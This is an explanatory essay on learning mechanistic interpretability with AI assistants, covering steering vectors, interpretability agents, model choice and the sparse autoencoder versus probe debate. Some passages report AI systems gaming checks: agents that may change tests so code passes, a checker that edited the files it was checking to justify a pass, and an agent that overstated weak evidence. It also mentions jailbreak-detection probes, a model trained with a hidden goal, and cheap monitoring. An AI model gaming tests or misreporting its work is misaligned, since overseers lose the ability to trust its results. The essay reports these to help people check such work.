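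Models tend to soften their criticism of the user's own work. Nanda gets around this by pretending that someone else wrote it. When he tried this on one of his blog posts, the feedback had sections headed "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". A learner might say that a friend wants brutally honest feedback, or present their own explanation as a stranger's and say that it seems wrong.

A model told to expect flaws may invent some. Nanda accepts this because he prefers too many objections to too few. That works for an expert, who can dismiss the bad ones, but a beginner may abandon a correct explanation. It helps to ask the model to support each objection with a quotation from the paper, as long as the learner checks that the quotation is real. Nanda recommends asking for quotations to people worried about invented answers, though he often doesn't do it himself.

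Nanda also asks several models the same question and has one of them criticise the others' answers. If two models make the same point independently, he thinks it is probably not a hallucination. In a small field, though, models may have learned from the same few tutorials. Two models could easily agree, wrongly, that the 2022 ROME paper introduced activation patching, because Nanda's own guide from that year made the same mistake.

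### A happiness vector from 64 prompts

One exercise in the guide uses a language model as a tool in the experiment. The learner has a model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 small, and saves the residual stream at the middle layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}h(\text{happy}_i)-\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}h(\text{sad}_i)$$

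Here $h$ can be the average activation over a prompt's tokens. This is the same calculation as the mass-mean probe for truth. While GPT-2 small generates text, the learner adds $\alpha v$ to its residual stream, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A language model then rates how happy each text sounds, and the ratings should rise.

An assistant can write all of this in one go, but the code can be wrong without producing an error message. Nanda warns learners to leave out each prompt's first token, because its activation is often unusually large. Including it might seem harmless, because TransformerLens normally starts every prompt with the same marker. The marker can't attend to anything after it, so its activation is identical in happy and sad prompts and ought to cancel out.

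The marker's vector cancels only if the prompts have the same length. Suppose it has length 3,000 and other tokens' vectors have length 100. If every happy prompt has 8 tokens and every sad one has 12, the marker makes up 1/8 of one average and 1/12 of the other. The difference still contains 1/24 of the marker's vector, which has length 125 and is longer than an ordinary token's vector. The learner's steering vector would largely reflect the length of the prompts.

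Nanda's other warning is to try many values of $\alpha$, because the results depend heavily on it. There are further ways for the code to run and the conclusion to be wrong:

| Mistake | What the learner might see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Including the first token | A large vector that partly records prompt length | Leave the token out and compare the two vectors |
| Saving activations after a layer but adding the vector before it | A weaker or different effect | Use the same named point for both steps |
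| Trying one value of $\alpha$ | No effect, or gibberish | Plot the ratings for several values, including zero and negative ones |
| Happy prompts full of exclamation marks | Higher ratings because the text has more exclamation marks | Match the punctuation in the two sets |

The exclamation marks are the hardest of these to notice because the ratings would go up as the learner hoped. If the same assistant wrote the prompts and the rating instructions, it may treat exclamation marks as a sign of happiness in both. The learner should also read the generated text and steer with a random vector of the same length, to see whether any large disturbance changes the ratings. An assistant can write these controls quickly, but a beginner has to know to ask for them.

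### Which code to write by hand

In 2025, Nanda told people working through ARENA to write the code themselves and use an assistant only as a tutor, in a browser, without copying its code. But he thinks assistants should be a core part of research. He prefers Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, to agents that write whole programs from a command line, because Cursor makes it easier to read the code. If an assistant wrote most of a key experiment, he recommends redoing it by hand before writing up the result.

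*Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, advises participants in a 30-hour research sprint to have AI write all the code. BlueDot argues that coding with AI is a skill worth practising, and that 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, so participants should spend the time choosing experiments, updating their ideas and writing up.

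BlueDot and Nanda disagree mainly about what a first project is for. Nanda's mini-projects each take about thirty hours, and he wants beginners to use them to practise writing and debugging experiments. He tells them not to worry yet about research taste, the judgement needed to choose good questions, because it takes months to develop. BlueDot wants beginners to practise research taste in their first project, which makes sense for someone who already programs well. Its method for checking the code is weaker. Participants ask the model that wrote the code to summarise it, then keep asking questions until they feel confident. If the model got the experiment wrong, its summary may describe the intended code instead of the actual code, so participants should at least run the code on a tiny example with a known answer.

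McDougall changed ARENA's advice in February 2026. ARENA had told people to do the exercises without GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, because details such as the matrix multiplications in attention mattered for understanding. McDougall still thought this was partly true, but now leaned towards having more people use language models to move through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Beginners may struggle to tell which exercises are worthwhile. In the induction head exercise, the line worth writing by hand is the one with the offset of $n-1$, and an assistant can do the plotting.

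He gave four reasons to use ARENA's material instead of simply giving a coding agent a paper:

- **Reliability.** He has tested the notebooks, so learners don't lose time to broken imports, old library versions or models that a provider no longer supports.
- **Pedagogy.** The explanations, documented functions and tests lead learners through a topic in a sensible order.
- **Context.** Each set explains why the work matters and how it relates to other exercises and papers.
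- **Scepticism.** Some exercises show how this kind of research can fail, such as the failed steering experiment in the set on emergent misalignment.

McDougall wrote the material, so he has an interest in it remaining useful. Of his reasons, reliability will probably weaken fastest, since agents can increasingly repair a broken import. Scepticism is the strongest reason. He warned that agents write good first drafts of code and tests, but that with more attempts they may change the tests so that the code passes. An assistant working through ARENA didn't write its tests, so they are a useful check on the assistant's work as long as it can't edit them.

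ARENA's new website has an assistant in a sidebar. Learners can select course material as context and ask the assistant questions about it, or download the material to use with another model. McDougall suggests downloading the material when starting a project on one of the topics. Both options make Nanda's advice about context much easier to follow, but learners still have to decide whether to ask for a hint or for the finished function.

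Nanda bases his view that assistants help newcomers on his impression of the people he supervises. He found one group strikingly better than a group six months earlier, and thinks better language models explain a good part of the difference. This is weak evidence, because the groups contained different people and his own supervision may have improved. It also concerns how much research people got done with an assistant. Measuring what they learned would require testing them without one.

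### Agents that explain circuits

Experiments on AI agents indicate which parts of an assistant's work a learner most needs to check, though they measure the assistants and not the people who use them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose internal algorithms were known in advance. Each agent received a circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The circuits contained 163 attention heads and MLPs in total. The agent examined these one at a time, proposed a role for each, intervened on it to test the proposal, and tried again if the test failed.

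| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts given the right label, out of five possible labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the written descriptions of parts, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs that finished without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

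The label scores overstate the agents' ability. An agent that always chose the most common label would have scored 44%, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 for its descriptions. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted what they had observed. More of the failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run or never settled the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half its code runs failed. A learner can therefore treat an assistant's guess about a head as a reasonable starting point, but should read the test closely before accepting that it confirmed the guess.

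Khan and colleagues left out two models trained on indirect object identification because an agent might remember the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* raises the same concern about an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested against six published circuit analyses, including those of indirect objects and acronyms. The agent chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls for each part of a circuit, and seemed competitive with the human researchers. But the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response. It also showed signs of having memorised at least one circuit, and could guess others from superficial clues.

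The published answers weren't fully reliable either. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A learner replicating that circuit with an assistant might have changed an accurate result to match the paper.

### Checking research by running its code

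Bai and colleagues, whose agents replicated the acronym circuit, tested whether an AI checker does better when it can run the code rather than only read about it. They collected 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications of known results by agents, ten answers by agents to open-ended questions, and ten repositories written by people. Their checker, built on Claude Code, looked at whether the claims matched the evidence, whether the results could be reproduced, and whether the findings held for new models or data. When it reran an experiment, it couldn't see the original report, which made it harder to copy the expected answer.

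Human reviewers used the same checklists and found 87 failures. The checker found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. If all of these failures were real, the checker found 118 of 138 (86%) and the reviewers found 87 (63%). The checker and the reviewers agreed on more than 80% of judgements. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the checker could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These restricted versions often failed work that the reviewers had passed, so a learner who asks an assistant to review code without running it may get many false alarms.

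More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. That figure partly reflects a strict rule, since the checker ran three times and a project failed an item if any run failed it. The human evidence is also limited, because the reviewers were three of the authors and each project had only one reviewer. Some disagreements were matters of taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code counted as redundant.

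A beginner could make or overlook several of the failures. An agent replicating the indirect object circuit wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the explanation, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one on average. Anyone who remembered that the original circuit kept 87% would have known something was badly wrong. In another project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts.

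The human reviewers also caught errors the checker missed. One noticed that an agent had reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 across several multilingual tasks when the number came from translation alone. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, which is close to what McDougall feared agents would do with tests. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the edits, and Bai and colleagues also restricted the checker's access to the files.

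*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers, and both agents reproduced a large share of the findings from the original data and code. The tasks included only results that people had already reproduced, and the agents didn't have to choose the methods. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can recognize a badly designed interpretability experiment.

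A learner can use part of the same approach by giving a second assistant the code, data and instructions, but not the write-up, and asking it to reproduce the main number. That would expose a mistake like the acronym agent's use of only 20 examples, but not necessarily a poor comparison. For example, rerunning the hackathon project on pronouns could have reproduced its 65% figure exactly without revealing the problem Nanda saw in its comparison sentences.

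## Whether shared tutorials narrowed the choice of models

Many of the exercises described so far use GPT-2 small, even though an assistant can load almost any open model for a learner. Some people worry that newcomers learn on this model and a few others of similar size, then keep studying them because they are familiar, so that the field's findings come from too few models. The worry is justified only if research is concentrated on a few models, tutorials are part of the reason, and findings from those models fail to hold in others. There is reasonable evidence for the first and third conditions, but very little about the role of tutorials.

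### Counting models

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research had covered just three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models, and GPT-based text models. This is the judgement of many experienced researchers, but they give no count. The GPT family is also much wider than GPT-2 small, since their examples of work on it include the tiny models of Elhage and colleagues and the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, as well as the indirect object circuit.

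Nobody seems to have counted how many papers in the field study GPT-2 small. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It surveys 184 papers that ran experiments on openly available transformers, drawn from the 411 works cited in the primer by Ferrando and colleagues. For each paper, it records the largest model and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, where guessing would get about 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

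These figures show that researchers mostly studied weak models, but they don't show that researchers kept returning to the same one. A paper on both GPT-2 small and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model counts only under Llama. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues drew only on papers cited by one survey, and they left out papers that used only custom models, which excluded much of the work on toy models.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research in a neighbouring field, the study of what language models know about syntax, and counts the results for each model. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT, GPT-2 and two variants of BERT together account for 62%. The review attributes this mainly to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. Interest in the subject took off soon after BERT appeared, years before TransformerLens or ARENA existed,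 so a field can concentrate on one model without them.

To settle this question, someone would have to sample mechanistic interpretability papers and record the exact models each one used, the year, the software library and how the first author learned the subject. The most informative comparison would be between GPT-2 small and models of about the same size that TransformerLens also supports, such as GPT-Neo and Pythia-160M, because neither hardware nor software explains a preference among them. If people who learned from tutorials chose GPT-2 small more often than other researchers did, and still chose it two or three papers later, that would be good evidence that tutorials narrowed the choice of models. If both groups chose it equally often, its popularity would more likely be due to something that affects everyone, such as wanting to compare results with earlier papers.

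### What a shared test model is good for

GPT-2 small takes very little compute to run, and people who use it can check their results against one another's. When Zhang and Nanda tested different ways of patching activations, one technique missed two name mover heads. They could tell only because Wang and colleagues had already found three. On an unfamiliar model, the same technique would have produced a plausible plot showing only one name mover head.

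Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 small and three newer models in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They wanted a range of sizes, families and abilities, and also considered how prominent each model was in the field. They chose two tasks that were already well studied, indirect object identification and arithmetic, and added two sets of multiple-choice questions because few researchers had looked at them. They warned that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead people to improve their methods on a narrow range of inputs.

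| Model | Indirect objects | Questions about an object's colour | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% |

The table gives the accuracy that Mueller and colleagues measured without example answers in the prompt. It makes little sense to explain how a model does a task it can't do, so GPT-2 small is useful for only one of these tasks. Someone who studies only GPT-2 small can't investigate how a language model subtracts or answers a science question, and this may be a bigger problem than any finding that fails to transfer. Mueller and colleagues also suspected that such a small model might use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones.

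Even a well-studied circuit is a poor standard for judging methods, because the published version may be incomplete. For part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues therefore used a fifth model, which they trained to carry out the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified. They could then check whether a method had found the right connections.

Results from a shared model are comparable only if people also share the prompts and the scoring. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small does not solve the indirect object task. The model's top prediction was right only 13% of the time, and it preferred the indirect object to the subject 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3% for that preference. Strict scoring could explain the 13%, but the 57% and 99.3% compare the same two names, so the prompts or the code probably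 differed. Mueller and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing a fixed set of prompts, each matched with altered versions for patching.

### Changing only the random seed

Before asking whether a finding holds in a different kind of model, a researcher can ask whether it holds in the same model trained again from new random weights. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism in two models, and proposes five ways in which parts of two models could correspond.

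| Correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job |
| Developmental | Parts that form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | Parts in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Parts that interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | Parts with a similar geometric arrangement of weights or activations |

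Trott regards the first as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the others as additional evidence. Trott tested the idea on previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, in Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The experiment covered nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 16 copies of each model saved at different points in training. Trott ran every copy on ten English stories and scored each head by its average attention to the previous token, much like the induction score in ARENA's exercises.

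In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves for the strongest head had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Someone who has learned from GPT-2 small that previous-token heads exist can reasonably expect to find them in another model, but a label such as L9H9 applies only to the model it came from. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple kind of head and models trained on the same data, and measured only where the heads attended, so the results don't show that the heads did the same job in every model.

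In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seed. Each test used two prompts with different repeated names, and therefore different answers. They copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's. The test succeeded if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer. They tried every possible set drawn from each model's 14 most influential heads ($2^{14}$, or 16,384, sets) on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

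All six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the answers right. To make the test succeed more than 90% of the time, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. With a 95% threshold, some of the five models that differed only in seed needed two heads and others three. These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because they only have to carry the answer at the last token, so they leave out the heads that computed it earlier.

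The difference between needing two heads and needing three is easy to exaggerate. With a 90% threshold, a model whose best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time needs two, while an almost identical model whose best pair succeeds 89.9% of the time needs three. In one model that He and colleagues followed through training, the number went from two to three and back to two. Small samples add to the problem, because when the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put some set above it 38% of the time. A beginner who compares two models on a few dozen sentences could easily find a difference that doesn't exist.

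Single neurons match less well across models than attention heads do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. The models may still have learned the same features, because superposition allows them to spread those features over different combinations of neurons. But the low match rate is a good reason not to base a general claim on one neuron in one model.

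### From GPT-2 small to Llama

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether findings transfer to a newer model family. It began as a replication of a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, which examined what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact stored in the model. For example, given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple".

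When a prompt contains a false answer, GPT-2 small usually copies it. The model gave the true answer to only 5% of 6,098 such prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues raised this share to 46% by multiplying by five the attention from the last token to the false answer in two heads, L10H7 and L11H10. The same heads also lower the score of the right name in the indirect object task, and in both cases they seem to suppress a word that they attend to. Readers can notice this connection because both groups studied the same model, which is an advantage of concentrating research on one model that benchmark scores don't measure.

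The main findings also held in Pythia 6.9B, but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, only one head strongly favoured the false answer, and many heads each contributed a little to the true one. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pythia 6.9B is nearly as large as the Llama model. Llama may spread the task over more heads, or the method may have missed the important ones. Dotsinski and colleagues searched for important heads by using the logit lens to read early predictions, a technique that other researchers have found unreliable in larger models. About half of the final score for each answer also appeared suddenly in Llama's last layer, which they couldn't explain. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether either the finding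 or the logit lens transfers to other models.

Some of the original result didn't generalise within GPT-2 small. More than half of its prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subjects, most answers were still false after the same change to the two heads. And when Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads. To test whether a finding is general, researchers should therefore vary the prompts before they vary the model, or at least vary both.

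*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares the circuit for indirect object identification and two other kinds of circuit across three sizes of Pythia and three of Qwen 2.5, up to about 7 billion parameters. This separates the effects of size and family better than comparing two models would, but it can't isolate architecture because the two families also had different training data. For the indirect object task, the paper scores each head by deleting it on only 20 sentences. Backup heads can compensate for a deleted head, so this method could miss some of the most important ones.

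Methods can sometimes transfer even between different architectures. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that applied Wang and colleagues' approach to a state space model, an alternative to the transformer. They think researchers may be missing useful information by rarely comparing model families, since studying one model can't show which findings are specific to it.

### Tutorials and other causes

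Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers keep researchers on small models. They built a system to remove those barriers, so they have an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible for the largest models. Running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. Hardware is a much weaker reason to choose GPT-2 small over other small models, since Trott ran all 36 Pythia models, at every stage of training, on a 2022 Mac laptop.

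Library support doesn't explain much either, at least by 2025. Dotsinski and colleagues used TransformerLens for GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama, but they needed an H100, an expensive data-centre GPU that few beginners have.

Early papers probably influenced the choice of models more than tutorials did. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-2 small before anyone had described the circuit they found in it, so there was no tutorial on that circuit yet. They believed theirs was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Their work gave anyone with a new method a reason to try it on the same model, even if they had never used a tutorial. Nanda and McDougall then based their teaching material on the published result. The tutorials therefore seem to have spread a choice that researchers had already made, and they may have made it last longer.

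Some of the shared material encouraged people to study a variety of models. In his list of open problems, Nanda asked beginners to look for the circuit in GPT-Neo and the Stanford models, and at least one hackathon entrant did so. But the hackathon projects on pronouns and on sequences both used GPT-2 small. Those two projects are consistent with the claim that people stay with the model they learned on, but a small, familiar model also suits a weekend project.

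### New default models

By September 2025, Nanda was recommending Qwen3 as the default family for people starting research. It came in a good range of sizes, and each model could answer directly or reason at length first. Most were also dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, which makes them easier to study. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent alternatives for work that didn't need reasoning, and still suggested GPT-2 small for practising basic techniques. Keeping GPT-2 small for practice is sensible because beginners need known answers to check against, while research requires a model that can do the task being studied.

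It has also become easier to study newer models without a powerful computer. The sample code from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loads Llama 3.1 8B and changes three of its neurons. With one extra setting, the same code runs on shared remote machines if the service hosts the model.

If most newcomers move to Qwen3, research could become concentrated again, and their findings will depend on a different company's choices. Trott notes that the models available to researchers mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of the models people could build. Using two model families for a first serious project would be an easy precaution.

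The change in advice also offers a way to test the influence of teaching material, by comparing the models chosen by people who entered the field shortly before and shortly after September 2025. If newcomers switched to Qwen3 while established researchers kept using the same models as before, the advice probably influenced the newcomers' choice. If both groups switched together, Nanda may have been recommending what the field was already using.

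## Whether shared tutorials narrowed the choice of methods

Someone who switches from GPT-2 small to Qwen3 can keep using the method they learned in their first tutorial. In 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the popular choice. By March 2025, three studies had found that much simpler methods did better on practical tasks. This raises the question of why so many people had chosen SAEs.

### Three explanations

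Tutorials may have led newcomers to use certain methods, or the leading laboratories may have influenced both newcomers and tutorial writers. Newcomers may also have picked the best methods available. These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different orders of events.

| Explanation | Before the method becomes popular | After strong evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials steered newcomers | Teaching material appears first, and people who used it adopt the method sooner than others | Newcomers keep using the method until the tutorials change |
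| Laboratories steered newcomers and tutorials | Laboratory papers appear first, then tutorials and newcomers' projects at about the same time | Tutorials and newcomers change course after the laboratories do |
| The method was the best available | Favourable comparisons with other methods appear first | Everyone moves to the better method, whoever published the comparison |

The last row is too strict for a new method, which nobody has had time to compare with anything. People can reasonably try a method because it might turn out to be the best, as long as they drop it if it doesn't.

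### From two papers to a craze

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed using SAEs to undo superposition in a 2022 forum post. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people had discussed such ideas for years, but that the method became very popular only after two papers came out at about the same time in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote one under Sharkey's supervision through the mentoring programme MATS. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote the other, about a one-layer model.

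Nanda's favourite detail from the Anthropic paper shows why people were excited. The SAE had found a feature for Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and numbers, and closer inspection showed that there were three. One activated on numbers, because the way the model splits these strings into tokens makes a letter likely to come next. Another activated on strings that encoded ordinary text rather than gibberish. Nanda wouldn't have expected this from such a simple model. But examples like these don't show that an SAE is better than another method at a given task.

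McDougall released his Colab exercises on SAEs in late 2023, within about two months of Anthropic's paper. He had written them for the next ARENA course, but released them separately after talking to Nanda and others involved in MATS. This suggests that some trainees wanted to learn about SAEs before a course on them existed. In the last exercise set, learners study an SAE trained on a language model. One of its features responds to an opening bracket in code for Django, a web framework, and helps predict the word "django".

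The laboratories then scaled up the method. In 2024, Anthropic published SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. Nanda, who leads the team, later called SAEs "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024.

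Laboratories also influenced newcomers by training large SAEs and giving them away. Nanda estimated that Gemma Scope took about 20 petabytes of storage and as much computing power as training GPT-3. No beginner could have afforded that, but anyone could download the SAEs or explore them in a browser on the website Neuronpedia. A tutorial on using large SAEs would have been of little use without such releases.

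The available paper counts cover the whole field, not just SAEs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, which implies about 27 in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs and their applications, but its search concentrated on 2024 to 2026, so the total is weak evidence of when the growth began.

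The exercises therefore came after the first papers and before most of the growth, so tutorials can't have started the trend, though they may have sped it up. One of the two founding papers came from a mentoring programme, so the laboratories didn't start the trend alone.

### Testing SAEs against simpler methods

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods on two practical tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of Gemma Scope's features. For each concept, they built 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. The detection test also included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, this might be a text about a bank that lends money.

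In the steering test, a language model gave each text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method couldn't win just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, was the best way to steer, and finetuning, which means training the model further, came second. Simple methods such as the difference between two average activations were best at detection. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. ARENA's truth probe exercise and Nanda's happiness vector both use the difference between averages, so a beginner could write a better detector than an SAE in a few lines of code.

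The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The other trained methods learned each concept from labelled examples, whereas the SAE used a feature it had learned without labelled examples and an automatic label for that feature. If the label was wrong, the SAE failed a test on a concept its feature had never represented. Wu and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which did well at both tasks. But someone who wants to detect a known concept can usually collect 144 examples, so the comparison is still relevant to them.

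In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, tested SAEs in conditions that might favour them. They compared classifiers trained on SAE features with ordinary ones when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers did not consistently win in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described being repeatedly misled by promising results for SAEs that vanished once they found a stronger baseline. A beginner with only a weekend for the project would probably have stopped at the promising results. The team had wanted SAEs to win and had published a more positive account a few months earlier.

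### Harmful prompts and a 0.999 score

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published negative results from DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members included Nanda and McDougall. They had tried to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

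The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns, such as the wording of a particular jailbreak. They measured performance by the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
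|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations | 0.002 lower than the first row | 0.048 lower than the first row |

The last row suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. A drop of 0.048 lowers the score to about 0.951, so the probe would rank about one pair in 20 incorrectly instead of one in 1,000. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

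SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues, which presumably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the comparison against SAEs, though Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods.

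An SAE can miss a useful concept because it is trained to use few features at a time. Nanda gives the example of a model that represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". On the word "elephant", an SAE can use one feature instead of two by including the first-letter information in its elephant feature. Its other feature then means something like "starts with E, but isn't the word elephant", so someone using it to find words that begin with E would miss "elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption, and a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, reduces it.

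### The case for keeping SAEs

Several researchers objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions. Tom McGrath argued that learning without labels is the only way to discover something new, and said he cared more about this goal than about the details of SAEs. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, pointed out that even a perfect SAE might not make a probe generalise better. He thought the experiment tested a claim about interpretability in general, that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, the source of ARENA's probing exercise, so he had no obvious reason to underrate probes.

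This is a good objection to treating the jailbreak experiment as decisive, and Smith and colleagues had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should have won. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of the whole pattern of evidence: SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, researchers kept finding new flaws in them, and most of the successes seemed contrived or involved discovering something unknown. He thought useful applications should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

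The successes came in cases where nobody knew in advance what to look for, so nobody could have collected labelled examples for a probe. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with SAEs finished first, though a team without access to the model's internals came second, ahead of another interpretability team. SAEs also did better than established methods at generating hypotheses about why people click on some newspaper headlines and not others.

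Marks defended another use, for cases where people know what they want to remove but have no examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They read descriptions of the features, picked out the ones related to gender and removed them, without needing biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting certain words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that this made the result less impressive, but still thought the approach could work on harder problems.

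### Nanda's change of mind

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had once thought SAEs might transform the field and now considered them a fairly useful tool. He had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Probes appealed to him partly because they are cheap. If a company uses a probe to select the most suspicious 1% of a model's activity and runs an expensive monitor only on that, its monitoring bill falls about 100-fold.

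Nanda initially hoped researchers might understand nearly everything important in a model. He now doubts that they will, but still expects partial understanding to be useful for safety. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team reported disappointment with its own and others' progress on the more ambitious goal. It proposed judging research by proxy tasks, measurable problems chosen because solving them should help with a larger aim. One example is finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a shift by the whole team.

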